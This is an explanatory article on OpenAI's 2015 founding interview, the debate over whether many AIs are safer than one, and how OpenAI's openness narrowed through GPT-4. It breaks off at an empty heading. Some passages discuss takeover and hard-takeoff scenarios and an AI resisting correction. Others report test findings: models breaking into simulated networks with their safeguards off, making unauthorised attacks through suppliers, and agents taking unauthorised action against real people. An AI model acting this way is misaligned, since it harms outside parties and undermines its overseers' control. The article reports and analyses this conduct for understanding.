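# The 2015 Musk and Altman Interview on OpenAI's Founding Safety Plan

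## The December 2015 interview and OpenAI's founding

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory, which its founders announced on 11 December 2015. On the same day its two co-chairs, the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their reasons to the technology journalist Steven Levy in "How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over", an interview in Backchannel, an online magazine on the publishing site Medium. Although both men feared advanced AI, they planned to build it in a nonprofit and make the results available to everyone, because they thought AI would be safer in many hands than in a few. People have argued about this plan ever since, most recently in court.

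### The setting in 2015

Superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, had only recently become a subject of general conversation. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014, and the dense book became a best-seller. It argued that true AI might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Many researchers disagreed. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute for the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, replied that AI would help people with real problems rather than exterminate them (Lashinsky, 2015, *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*).

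Musk and Altman sided with Bostrom. Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had told students at MIT that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to the BBC's *Tech giants pledge $1bn for 'altruistic AI' venture, OpenAI*. He had also committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, according to Murphy's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015). Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches young startups. Earlier in 2015, in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger but was unlikely to kill everybody.

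The other worry was Google. In 2014 it had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory working on general-purpose AI, and it employed many of the best people in deep learning, the technique behind most of the field's recent progress. Musk and Altman feared that such a lead could leave one company, state, person or AI with power that nobody else could check. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles their private messages, which Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts made public. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk thought it "probably worth a conversation". In February 2016, with OpenAI running, Musk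 complained of the "extreme mental stress" that DeepMind caused him and of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes an account of the founders discussing over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer, because competing systems would check and balance each other.

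### The announcement

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed the announcement for the OpenAI team, and *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it in full the same day. They described a nonprofit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. They expected that AI would, in the extreme case, match people at virtually every intellectual task, but declined to predict when. They wrote that by then the world should have a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its self-interest, and they hoped OpenAI would become one.

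They promised only that OpenAI would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share its patents, "if any", with the world. Levy described a firmer commitment to publishing in his introduction to the interview, writing that the venture "vows to make its results public and its patents royalty-free" (copied into a blog post by pbokelly, 2015, *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over*).

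In the interview, Altman used the term "open source", which describes work that anyone may inspect, use and change. In 2015 that mainly meant papers and code, and other organizations were releasing them too. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) noted that Google had just open-sourced its machine-learning software TensorFlow, and that Facebook had just done the same with the design of a server for training AI.

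Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google, became research director. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. The other founding members were the engineers and scientists Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Durk Kingma, Vicki Cheung, Pamela Vagata and Trevor Blackwell. OpenAI also had five advisers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

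The donors were Musk, Altman, Brockman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm. According to the announcement, they had together committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Only a fraction of the $1 billion ever reached the nonprofit. Musk had proposed the figure. Brockman and Altman had at first planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024), but on 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others did not provide.

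### One word, and two drafts

Copies of the announcement differ by one word. In Conn's copy, Brockman and Sutskever want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*, written moments after the post went up, has the same wording. The AFP story of 12 December, *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), and the BBC also quoted it. OpenAI's (2015) current page, still dated 11 December 2015, omits "safely" and does not note a change.

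The shorter wording, however, was already in use in December 2015. The Kurzweil Library has it in a report dated 11 December, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted it on 17 December in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* When and why "safely" was dropped is unknown. Without the word, the sentence no longer makes safety a limit on how widely OpenAI should spread AI, and the only limit is what OpenAI can manage. The founders were already privately discussing limits on openness.

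On 8 December Musk sent Altman his own three-paragraph draft of the opening, and Altman replied with a revision about an hour later. Neither version contained the word "safely".

| Version | How widely to spread AI | What recruits would face |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's draft, 8 December | "as broadly as possible", so that its power is "not overly concentrated" | "the pay is low" |
| Altman's draft, 8 December | "as broadly as possible", and not "in the hands of the few" | "the pay is low" |
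| Announcement in Conn's copy, 11 December | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" | "the work is difficult" |
| OpenAI's present page | "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" | "the work is difficult" |

Musk's draft was the grandest of these. He wanted AI to evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity", a phrase Altman cut. Both men described AI as an extension of individual human wills, "in the spirit of liberty". Both of those phrases reached the public, but the explicit warning against concentrated power did not.

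One sentence, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field," stayed the same in every version. Such a sentence mattered to Musk, who had told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," and added that he was not sure Brockman "totally gets that". This was a little unfair to Brockman, who had told Musk on 22 November that the message should appeal above all to researchers. Musk had then asked for a post aimed more at the general public, with a separate version for recruits.

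Recruiting was urgent. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. With the news due out that afternoon, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that he had.

The announcement was partly an advertisement, so its loftier sentences call for some caution. But the founders did not invent the safety argument for the press. Altman had made it to Musk privately on 24 June, when he proposed using the first general AI for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

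### What Musk and Altman told Levy

The interview quotations here come from blogs and news sites that excerpted the interview when responding to it. Brockman also took part, according to Elektor's *OpenAI*, but nearly all the quoted answers are from Musk and Altman.

Levy asked how the project had come about. Musk recalled, in a passage reprinted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, that he had talked with Altman, Hoffman, Thiel and others about how to raise the odds that AI would develop beneficially. They had concluded that a nonprofit "with no obligation to maximize profitability" would probably be a good thing. He added that they would be "very focused on safety".

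Musk then turned to what he called the philosophical element. He told Levy there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number. Musk's answer, the central claim of the interview, was tentative: "We think probably many is good."

Musk also wanted AI to be, as far as possible, an extension of individual human will. When Levy asked what that meant, Musk described each person as "essentially symbiotic with AI", in contrast to a large central intelligence that would be "kind of an other". He argued that email, social media and phone apps already make people superhuman in effect, and that people think of them as part of themselves rather than as alien. He wanted to guide AI in the same direction. This idea is separate from the preference for many AIs, since a world could have many AIs that were not extensions of anyone.

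In the exchange that Slate Star Codex quotes, Altman spoke of "individual empowerment". He said it was best for AI to make humans better and be free to everyone, and to avoid having a single entity "a million times more powerful than any human". He tied this to OpenAI's nonprofit status, saying that a for-profit company like Google has shareholders to enrich, whereas OpenAI could concentrate on what its founders believed best for the future of humanity. He told Murphy the same day that he hoped OpenAI, with "no fiduciary duty to shareholders", could collaborate widely with companies and universities.

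Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said it would "just be open source and useable by everyone" instead of by Google alone. He said anything the group developed would be available to all. People who adapted the work would not have to share the result, so a company could build a closed product on top of OpenAI's open one. In the quoted passages, Altman attached no safety condition to this openness and made no exception for superhuman systems. He went further than Brockman and Sutskever did in the announcement.

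Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a villain like Dr. Evil if he used its work. Musk called the question excellent and said that the founders had debated it "quite a bit". Altman replied that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would similarly work to stop the occasional bad actor. He claimed only that giving AI to everyone was less dangerous than having a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract that AI if it went "off the rails" or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

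Musk gave the same answer, according to The Kurzweil Library. He said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". If everyone had AI powers, he said, no person or small group could have "AI superpower".

IFLScience reported from the interview that OpenAI would start with eight researchers. Altman foresaw a "multi-decade project" that would eventually involve hundreds of people.

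### First reactions

Some of the early coverage was about talent. Higginbotham (2015), in *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI*, reported analyst Ben Thompson's view that the announcement could be read as a manifesto or as a recruiting advertisement. Thompson pointed to the line about "the best in the field", though he had not seen the emails that support his view. Higginbotham thought the nonprofit form and the pledge of openness would also attract researchers. She wrote that Facebook already published its work fairly quickly, while Google tended to wait until it had gained a strategic advantage from a finding.

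Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning who had just chaired the field's main conference, welcomed the venture but doubted that open code would spread the benefits of AI very far. In The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015), he compared publishing an algorithm to publishing a recipe, since people still need the ingredients (data) and the ovens (vast computing facilities). He suspected that Google and Facebook shared their methods freely because the companies' real value lay in the data they kept. Altman told Higginbotham that OpenAI's researchers would have data from Tesla, and that he would try to get them data from Y Combinator's startups. This would help OpenAI but not outsiders who had only its published algorithms.

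On the day of the launch, Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, welcomed such an organisation but regretted that it included no one from outside the technology industry, such as officials from Washington or activists for communities that algorithms had treated unfairly. *Is OpenAI Solving the Wrong Problem?*, by hype7 on the technology site Slashdot, summarised a Harvard Business Review article about OpenAI's nonprofit form. The article found it striking that people who had done so well out of capitalism would step outside it for this problem, and asked whether one organisation without a profit motive would be enough if the surrounding system was at fault.

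MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* also expressed doubt that the danger was near. Its reporter, who had spent the week at the conference Lawrence chaired, judged that even toddler-like intelligence would take much more than deep learning had so far achieved. Lashinsky, who had studied history at college, trusted that humans eventually harness their technologies.

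Lawrence, Higginbotham and Lashinsky did not address the claim that many AIs would restrain the dangerous ones. Alexander addressed it within the week, and by 2 January 2016 a correspondent had sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked Musk for his counter-arguments.

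## Whether many AIs are safer than one

Musk and Altman gave Levy their conclusion and some of their reasons, but they never set the argument out in steps. It needs at least five premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whatever OpenAI does.
2. The worst outcome is one AI, or one owner, far stronger than everyone else.
3. Most people are good, so their AIs will contain those of the bad ones.
4. People can steer the AIs they hold.
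5. Publishing research spreads the power of AI evenly.

Alexander's essay, published on Slate Star Codex six days after the interview, opens with a parable. In 1920 some rich and educated people worry that the first nation with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They start their own research programme and learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is so rare that one country could control the supply. Their physicists then find a design that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, though a slight mistake will probably blow up the hemisphere. Pleased to have ended the danger of monopoly, they send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

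The result in the story would be the same even if every household meant well, because the danger comes from mistakes, and the goodness of most people doesn't protect against them. Much of the later argument is about how closely AI resembles the bomb.

### Someone will build it anyway

Altman's email of 25 May 2015 started from the premise that AI was coming, then argued for beating Google to it. He added that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI's critics mostly accepted the premise, but it leaves open how fast AI comes and how carefully people build it, and a new laboratory can change both.

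Alexander described a race between two researchers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, so he will test his own for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Since testing takes time, Dr. Amoral wins if the two are evenly matched, and the hope had always been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing. The most careless person in the world then determines how much testing it gets. Alexander suspected that OpenAI's founders knew this and were gambling, because people in the field had told him that competition was already intensifying. He hoped they had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

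Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined the same worry more systematically. He separated the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem of getting whoever holds such an AI to use it for the common good. When everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them are near the front of the race at once. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of the AI is ready. A developer with a year's lead can add it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to a less careful rival. Any safety measure that makes an AI slower or weaker creates the same problem. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and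 the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

Openness might also bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time for safety work. Bostrom reasoned that safety researchers would probably share their results anyway, so more openness would speed them up less than it would speed up everyone else. He expected this effect to be modest and gave more weight to losing the option to pause.

Bostrom thought almost any form of openness desirable in the near term, because it lets more people use existing techniques cheaply. In the long term, it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, which was Musk's stated aim. Outsiders could also examine the systems. This might help safety more than performance, since developers can more easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe than about what it can do. Developers who expect to share in a rival's success also have less reason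 to cut corners on safety. Bostrom wanted everyone to publish safety techniques, even if they kept the rest of their work private. But he judged the effects of a closer race between developers to be negative on balance for anyone mainly concerned with humanity's long-term survival. People who give priority to those alive now might reasonably disagree, because faster progress could save some of them.

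*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 essay on the internet forum LessWrong, uses the race argument to object to OpenAI's existence. It says DeepMind had been comfortably ahead of everyone and could have stopped to check its work if it seemed about to do something dangerous. Once OpenAI became a credible rival, each team, trusting itself more than the other, had a reason to release an AI that was only probably safe before the other team released something worse. The essay considers it more likely that neither laboratory's research will lead to superintelligence, in which case the harm would be that OpenAI drew money and talent away from work on the control problem.

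This charge is serious, but it assumes that DeepMind would have used its lead to be careful. Musk did not believe that, and neither side could prove its view because the situation had never arisen.

### Monopoly as the worst outcome

Alexander considered the forms an AI monopoly might take and found none nearly as bad as extinction. He noted that Microsoft once seemed likely to take over the internet, but Apple and Google then overtook it. He worried little about inequality because software costs almost nothing to copy. If a company grew too powerful, he thought the government could break it up or regulate it.

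Alexander argued that for an AI to make its owner stronger than the government, it would have to outgrow the US military before officials noticed. That would take a hard takeoff, a jump from weak to superhuman AI too fast for people or rival AIs to respond. Giving everyone an AI would not help then, because there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controlled any of them. If such an AI did somehow stay obedient, Dr. Evil would be a real danger, and OpenAI should not be giving him its research. Alexander would have preferred constitutional government, but he thought even a secret takeover of the world by Google would be far less bad than human extinction.

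He also pointed out that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and mostly failed to press its advantage. He mentioned Hiroshima and Nagasaki as an exception, but they are awkward for his argument. The only country ever to use nuclear weapons in war did so when nobody could retaliate, which is what we would expect if Musk and Altman's premise were right.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was less inclined to trust governments. His reply to Alexander, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), argued that AI is so complex that companies could easily capture their regulators. He feared manipulation most. Companies that offer free services already sell their clients the chance to persuade users, and a conversational AI could include persuasion in ordinary conversation until its owners controlled society. Alexander's list does not include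 this danger, which requires neither a hard takeoff nor an army. Hibbard also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good if he worked in secret.

Musk also feared that an AI controlled by a single owner could be stolen. Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, asked him what a good future with AI would look like. Musk answered that no company or small group should control the technology, partly because "some evil dictator" or a foreign intelligence agency could steal it from a well-meaning owner. He said only that spreading AI widely was the best of the alternatives he could think of. But a dictator wouldn't need to steal a published AI, so the risk of theft supports the founding plan only if everyone else's AIs can hold his in check.

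Alexander is surely right that extinction is worse than monopoly, but monopoly could still deserve at least as much attention because it may be far more likely. Neither he nor the founders estimated the odds of either outcome.

### Good people and bad actors

Altman answered the Dr. Evil question by saying that the good majority's AIs would stop the occasional bad one. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a more careful version for a fact-checker at Wired, and Musk approved it. Brockman wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers".

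Bostrom doubted that having many AIs would be enough for safety, because at some level of technology attack may be cheaper than defence. He imagined an engineered microorganism that costs little to make but is extremely expensive to guard against. If many people could make one independently, someone would eventually release it by accident, for blackmail or in a war, no matter how many others wanted them not to. He thought the same might be true of cyberwarfare or drones.

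Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on how often malicious users succeed despite everyone else's defences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single holder of a powerful AI has a 1% chance of misusing it, and nobody can oppose him. Now suppose instead that 1,000 people hold it, 10 of them are malicious, and each of the 10 independently has a chance *q* of succeeding despite the others' defences. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰. If *q* is 1%, that is about 9.6%, almost ten times the risk from the single holder. The table gives the break-even value of *q*, below which spreading the AI is safer.

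| Single holder's chance of misuse | Break-even *q*: 1,000 holders, 10 malicious | Break-even *q*: 1,000,000 holders, 10,000 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.1% | about 0.0001% |
| 20% | about 2.2% | about 0.0022% |

In every case 99% of the holders are good, but the result also depends on how well defence works and how far one trusts the single holder, so two people can agree about human nature and still disagree about the plan. Musk, given what he thought of DeepMind, would presumably have put the chance of a bad single holder well above 1%. Altman could also object that more good AIs would mean better defences, so *q* should fall as AI spreads, though the last column shows that it would have to fall a long way. The calculation also understates the founders' case by counting all misuse as equally bad, when Altman's fear was that nobody could counteract misuse by a sole holder. It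 overstates their case by leaving out AIs that nobody controls.

Computer security has produced some of the first real evidence on attack and defence. The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards against such use switched off. In April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a much easier network.

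However, no security team was defending the simulated network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore cannot show whether an AI could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Altman's claim was about AIs opposing other AIs, so a test without a defending AI cannot settle it.

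Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attackers' lower costs partly to cheap open models, but found them exploiting only familiar weaknesses. The centre's head said software makers are also using AI to find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But Dave Chismon, a senior official at the centre, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If he is right, giving both sides the same AI helps the attackers more for now.

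### Steering the AIs

Altman and Levy discussed who would use a superintelligence as if using it would be easy. Alexander mocked this on Slate Star Codex, writing that if Dr. Evil controlled the first superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy", because any usable control was more than humanity had a right to expect.

Computers do what people tell them to do, which is often not what people meant. After years of work and with tens of millions of users, Google Maps still occasionally directed someone over a cliff, but Google could patch it. An AI more powerful than its makers might understand that they had intended something else and still resist being patched, much as people would resist aliens who said they had designed humans to eat their own children and had come to correct the mistake.

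A hard takeoff would make this far worse, because researchers could test only a weak version of the AI. Alexander imagined an AI as clever as a cow on 1 January that has begun building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He gave two reasons for taking such jumps seriously. First, evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to early humans with spears, but humans got from spears to nuclear weapons in only some tens of thousands. Second, once researchers had the basic principles, they might reach superintelligence just by simulating more neurons, since the size of the birth canal does not limit a computer as it does a human brain.

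Hibbard thought a fast takeoff of this kind was unlikely. The first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions could afford, and the winner of the race would already be using that power fairly efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden leap. An AI also needs knowledge, which it can gain only by interacting with the world, and that takes time. Nor did he think an AI could grow simply by adding neurons. Larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron as well as more neurons, so the resources needed may rise steeply with size. Open source might help a Dr. Amoral to work in secret, but his project would use so many resources that governments could find it and stop it if the public demanded this.

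Progress since 2016 has been fast, but closer to what Hibbard described than to what Alexander did. No developer has pulled so far ahead in a month that none of the others could catch up. This is only weak evidence about what happens above the human level, where Alexander's argument mainly applies. A slow takeoff would give people time to notice mistakes, but it would not solve the control problem, because they could not recall a faulty AI they had already published.

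Musk's answer was for people to merge with AI through a fast enough connection to the cortex. In his 2016 interview with Altman, he repeated his idea that phones and computers are already part of the self, but added that they communicate with the brain too slowly. If anyone who wanted to merge with AI could do so, he said, "then we solve the control problem as well", because "we are the AI, collectively". He compared the result to the cortex and the older limbic system, which mostly work well together, and said nobody wants to lose either one.

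The comparison is weak because those two parts of the brain evolved together and depend on each other, while a superintelligence might function very well without the slow human half. A faster connection would carry more information without giving an AI its owner's aims. Musk was also relying on people to finish the connection before anyone finished a dangerous AI, and someone malicious could use the same connection.

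Good owners can also lose control of their AIs, so they can't be counted as safe, as they were in the earlier illustration. If each of 1,000 holders independently had a 0.1% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that the failures would be independent. Openness encourages laboratories to build on the same code, so their AIs may share the same flaw. The chance of at least one failure would then be lower than 63%, but the AIs meant to contain it might all fail at once.

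Even if the AIs had no flaw in common, competition among them might not protect people. Bostrom observed that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet. He could imagine AIs competing for human customers as companies do, if a strong state enforced the law. Without such a state, people might be more like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever great power was winning.

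Present systems are far from superintelligent, but their makers cannot always control them. AISI reported in September 2026 that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through a target's suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI also disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

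### Equal shares

Brockman's version of the argument needed agents of about equal strength, and publishing algorithms does not make agents equally strong. Lawrence had already made this practical point by comparing an algorithm to a recipe. Bostrom argued that once everyone has the algorithms, influence depends more on computing power, and therefore on existing wealth and political power. He saw some merit in this, since one might prefer that governments, elites and ordinary people shape the future in proportion to what they already have, rather than whichever small team happens to make a breakthrough. Openness could therefore spread power if hardware were scarce. But if computing power were already plentiful and only one idea were missing, openness could concentrate power by giving a small group a better chance of supplying that idea and capturing everything.

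Hibbard defended open source but did not expect equality. He thought high costs would keep the first human-level AIs few, and that their earnings would buy more intelligence, which would earn more money. He valued openness because it lets the public see what the few large AIs are doing. His example was Volkswagen, which could misdescribe its emissions software because the software was protected as a trade secret. That is a good reason to publish, but it differs from Musk and Altman's because it only requires that the public can inspect AIs, not that everyone has a powerful one. Although companies now release capable models, AISI has found that the leading open ones are still four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability.

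Bostrom also considered a compromise in which a laboratory would publish freely while AI was weak, since the findings would spread anyway before they became dangerous, and stop publishing as the stakes rose. It would get the early benefits of openness without making the final race closer. But a laboratory that is free to close later has not credibly committed itself to sharing advanced AI, and that commitment was one of the main reasons for being open. Sutskever had already proposed much the same course to Musk in January 2016, in his private answer to Alexander's essay.

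## What "open" meant and how it narrowed

Altman told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Three weeks later, in January 2016, Sutskever proposed that OpenAI share its work while AI was weak and become more secretive as AI grew powerful. Whether these positions conflict depends on what "open" means, and the word can refer to at least five things.

| Kind of openness | What outsiders get | What Musk and Altman told Levy |
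|---|---|---|
| Published research | A description of a method, which they can try to reproduce | Promised |
| Released code | Software, which they may still have to train with their own data and computers | Promised, as "open source" |
| Open weights | A trained model, which they can run and alter on their own machines | Not mentioned, but the promise covered anything OpenAI developed |
| Access to a product | Use of a model on the company's computers, on the company's terms | Not offered as a substitute for open source |
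| A share in the benefits | Better medicines, cheaper services or money, but not necessarily any control over AI | The purpose of the whole project |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Someone who downloads them can keep using the model even if its maker goes bankrupt or decides to stop sharing it, but a customer who uses it through a website cannot. This difference matters to the founding plan because Musk and Altman wanted people to have AIs that could counter a powerful owner.

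The AI researcher Krakovna (2016) also argued in *Clopen AI* against treating openness as all or nothing. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, since it is hard to rebuild a working program from a paper. She called releasing all the code for a general AI "extremely unsafe", because anyone with enough computing power could run it and it would be difficult to shut down. But a laboratory could publish the part of the code that specifies the AI's goal without the part that pursues it, so the public could judge whether the goal was good. Altman made no such distinctions in the quoted parts of the interview, though he had been making some in private for months.

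### What the founders told one another

In an email to Musk on 24 June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that required, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. He also expected an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In the same email, he called the "distributed version of the future" the safest.

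On 20 November Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk objected to other parts of the proposed structure but not to this one. It is unclear whether OpenAI adopted the bylaw. Still, Altman was planning a board that could refuse to release an AI smarter than humans three weeks before he told Levy that such an AI would "just be open source".

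A correspondent, unnamed in the published emails, sent Alexander's essay to Musk on 2 January 2016 and warned him that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and might even increase the risk. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within minutes, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later.

Sutskever restated Alexander's worry about a hard takeoff without rebutting it, and concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk's full reply, five minutes later, was "Yup".

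Sutskever treated only one of the five kinds of openness, a share in the benefits, as permanent. He thought sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, but "for recruitment purposes", whereas Musk and Altman had presented openness to Levy as a way to make AI safe.

Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence of what he had agreed to, but OpenAI relied heavily on it in a 2024 post answering his lawsuit. The company wrote that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). In the body of the post, it quoted Sutskever's email but replaced the clause about recruitment with an ellipsis. However, Musk approved much the same position again in March 2016, after a fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research.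 Brockman drafted an answer saying that giving research away was the best approach for now, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits. Musk replied to the draft, "Sounds good".

Brockman wrote that answer for a magazine, so the founders were not trying to keep the exception secret. OpenAI also included the exception on an early "About" page, undated but from when it was a nonprofit with 60 researchers and engineers. The page made a promise not in the emails: "We will not keep information private for private benefit". In the long term, OpenAI expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private "when there are safety concerns". Anyone who read this page would have known that OpenAI might become less open, but would have expected safety to be the reason.

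### From the Charter to GPT-4

OpenAI repeated the warning in its Charter, a statement of principles that Clark (2018) described as recently published when testifying to Congress for OpenAI on 18 April 2018. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. In the 2015 launch announcement, Brockman and Sutskever had wanted AI itself to be broadly and evenly distributed, whereas the Charter's first principle is "Broadly distributed benefits".

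The first well-known case came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model, or program that writes by predicting the next word. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full one, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It then released larger versions in stages, and in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse, it released the full model's weights. For GPT-2, the founders' exception therefore worked much as Brockman had described it.

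In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper about GPT-3, a much larger successor, but not the weights. Customers could use the model only by sending text to OpenAI's computers and getting text back, a service the company soon charged for. OpenAI gave three reasons in its announcement that June: the income would pay for research, few outsiders had the means to run so large a model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it, which it could not do with an open-source model. The last reason reversed the 2015 argument, which had counted it as an advantage that nobody could take an AI away from its users.

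When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped publishing most of the research. It gave test results in a 98-page report but withheld the model's size and design, the hardware, the training method and how it had assembled the data, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". When the journalist Vincent asked about these reasons in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became capable of more harm.

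Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," Sutskever said. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AGI did not make sense if it was going to be extremely potent, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. He conceded that there was "merit" in critics' view that wider study of a model helps people make it safe, and said some academic institutions had access to OpenAI's systems for that purpose. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI, one of those critics, told Vincent that people need to know what data a model learned from to judge where it will fail, and that he would not trust, for example, a self-driving car that had never trained in snow.

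Sutskever described the dilemma more fully that April in a Stanford interview, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (Stanford eCorner, 2023). He gave the founders' own argument for openness, that it prevents power from concentrating among those who build AI. As a counterargument, he imagined an AI that could, on request, rent a building, hire technicians and run a biological laboratory by itself. He said that at some level of ability, publishing a model would be "obviously irresponsible". The interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for that reason or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever replied that models were not yet capable enough for safety to drive the decision and that the field was in a "competitive phase".

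### A partial return to open weights

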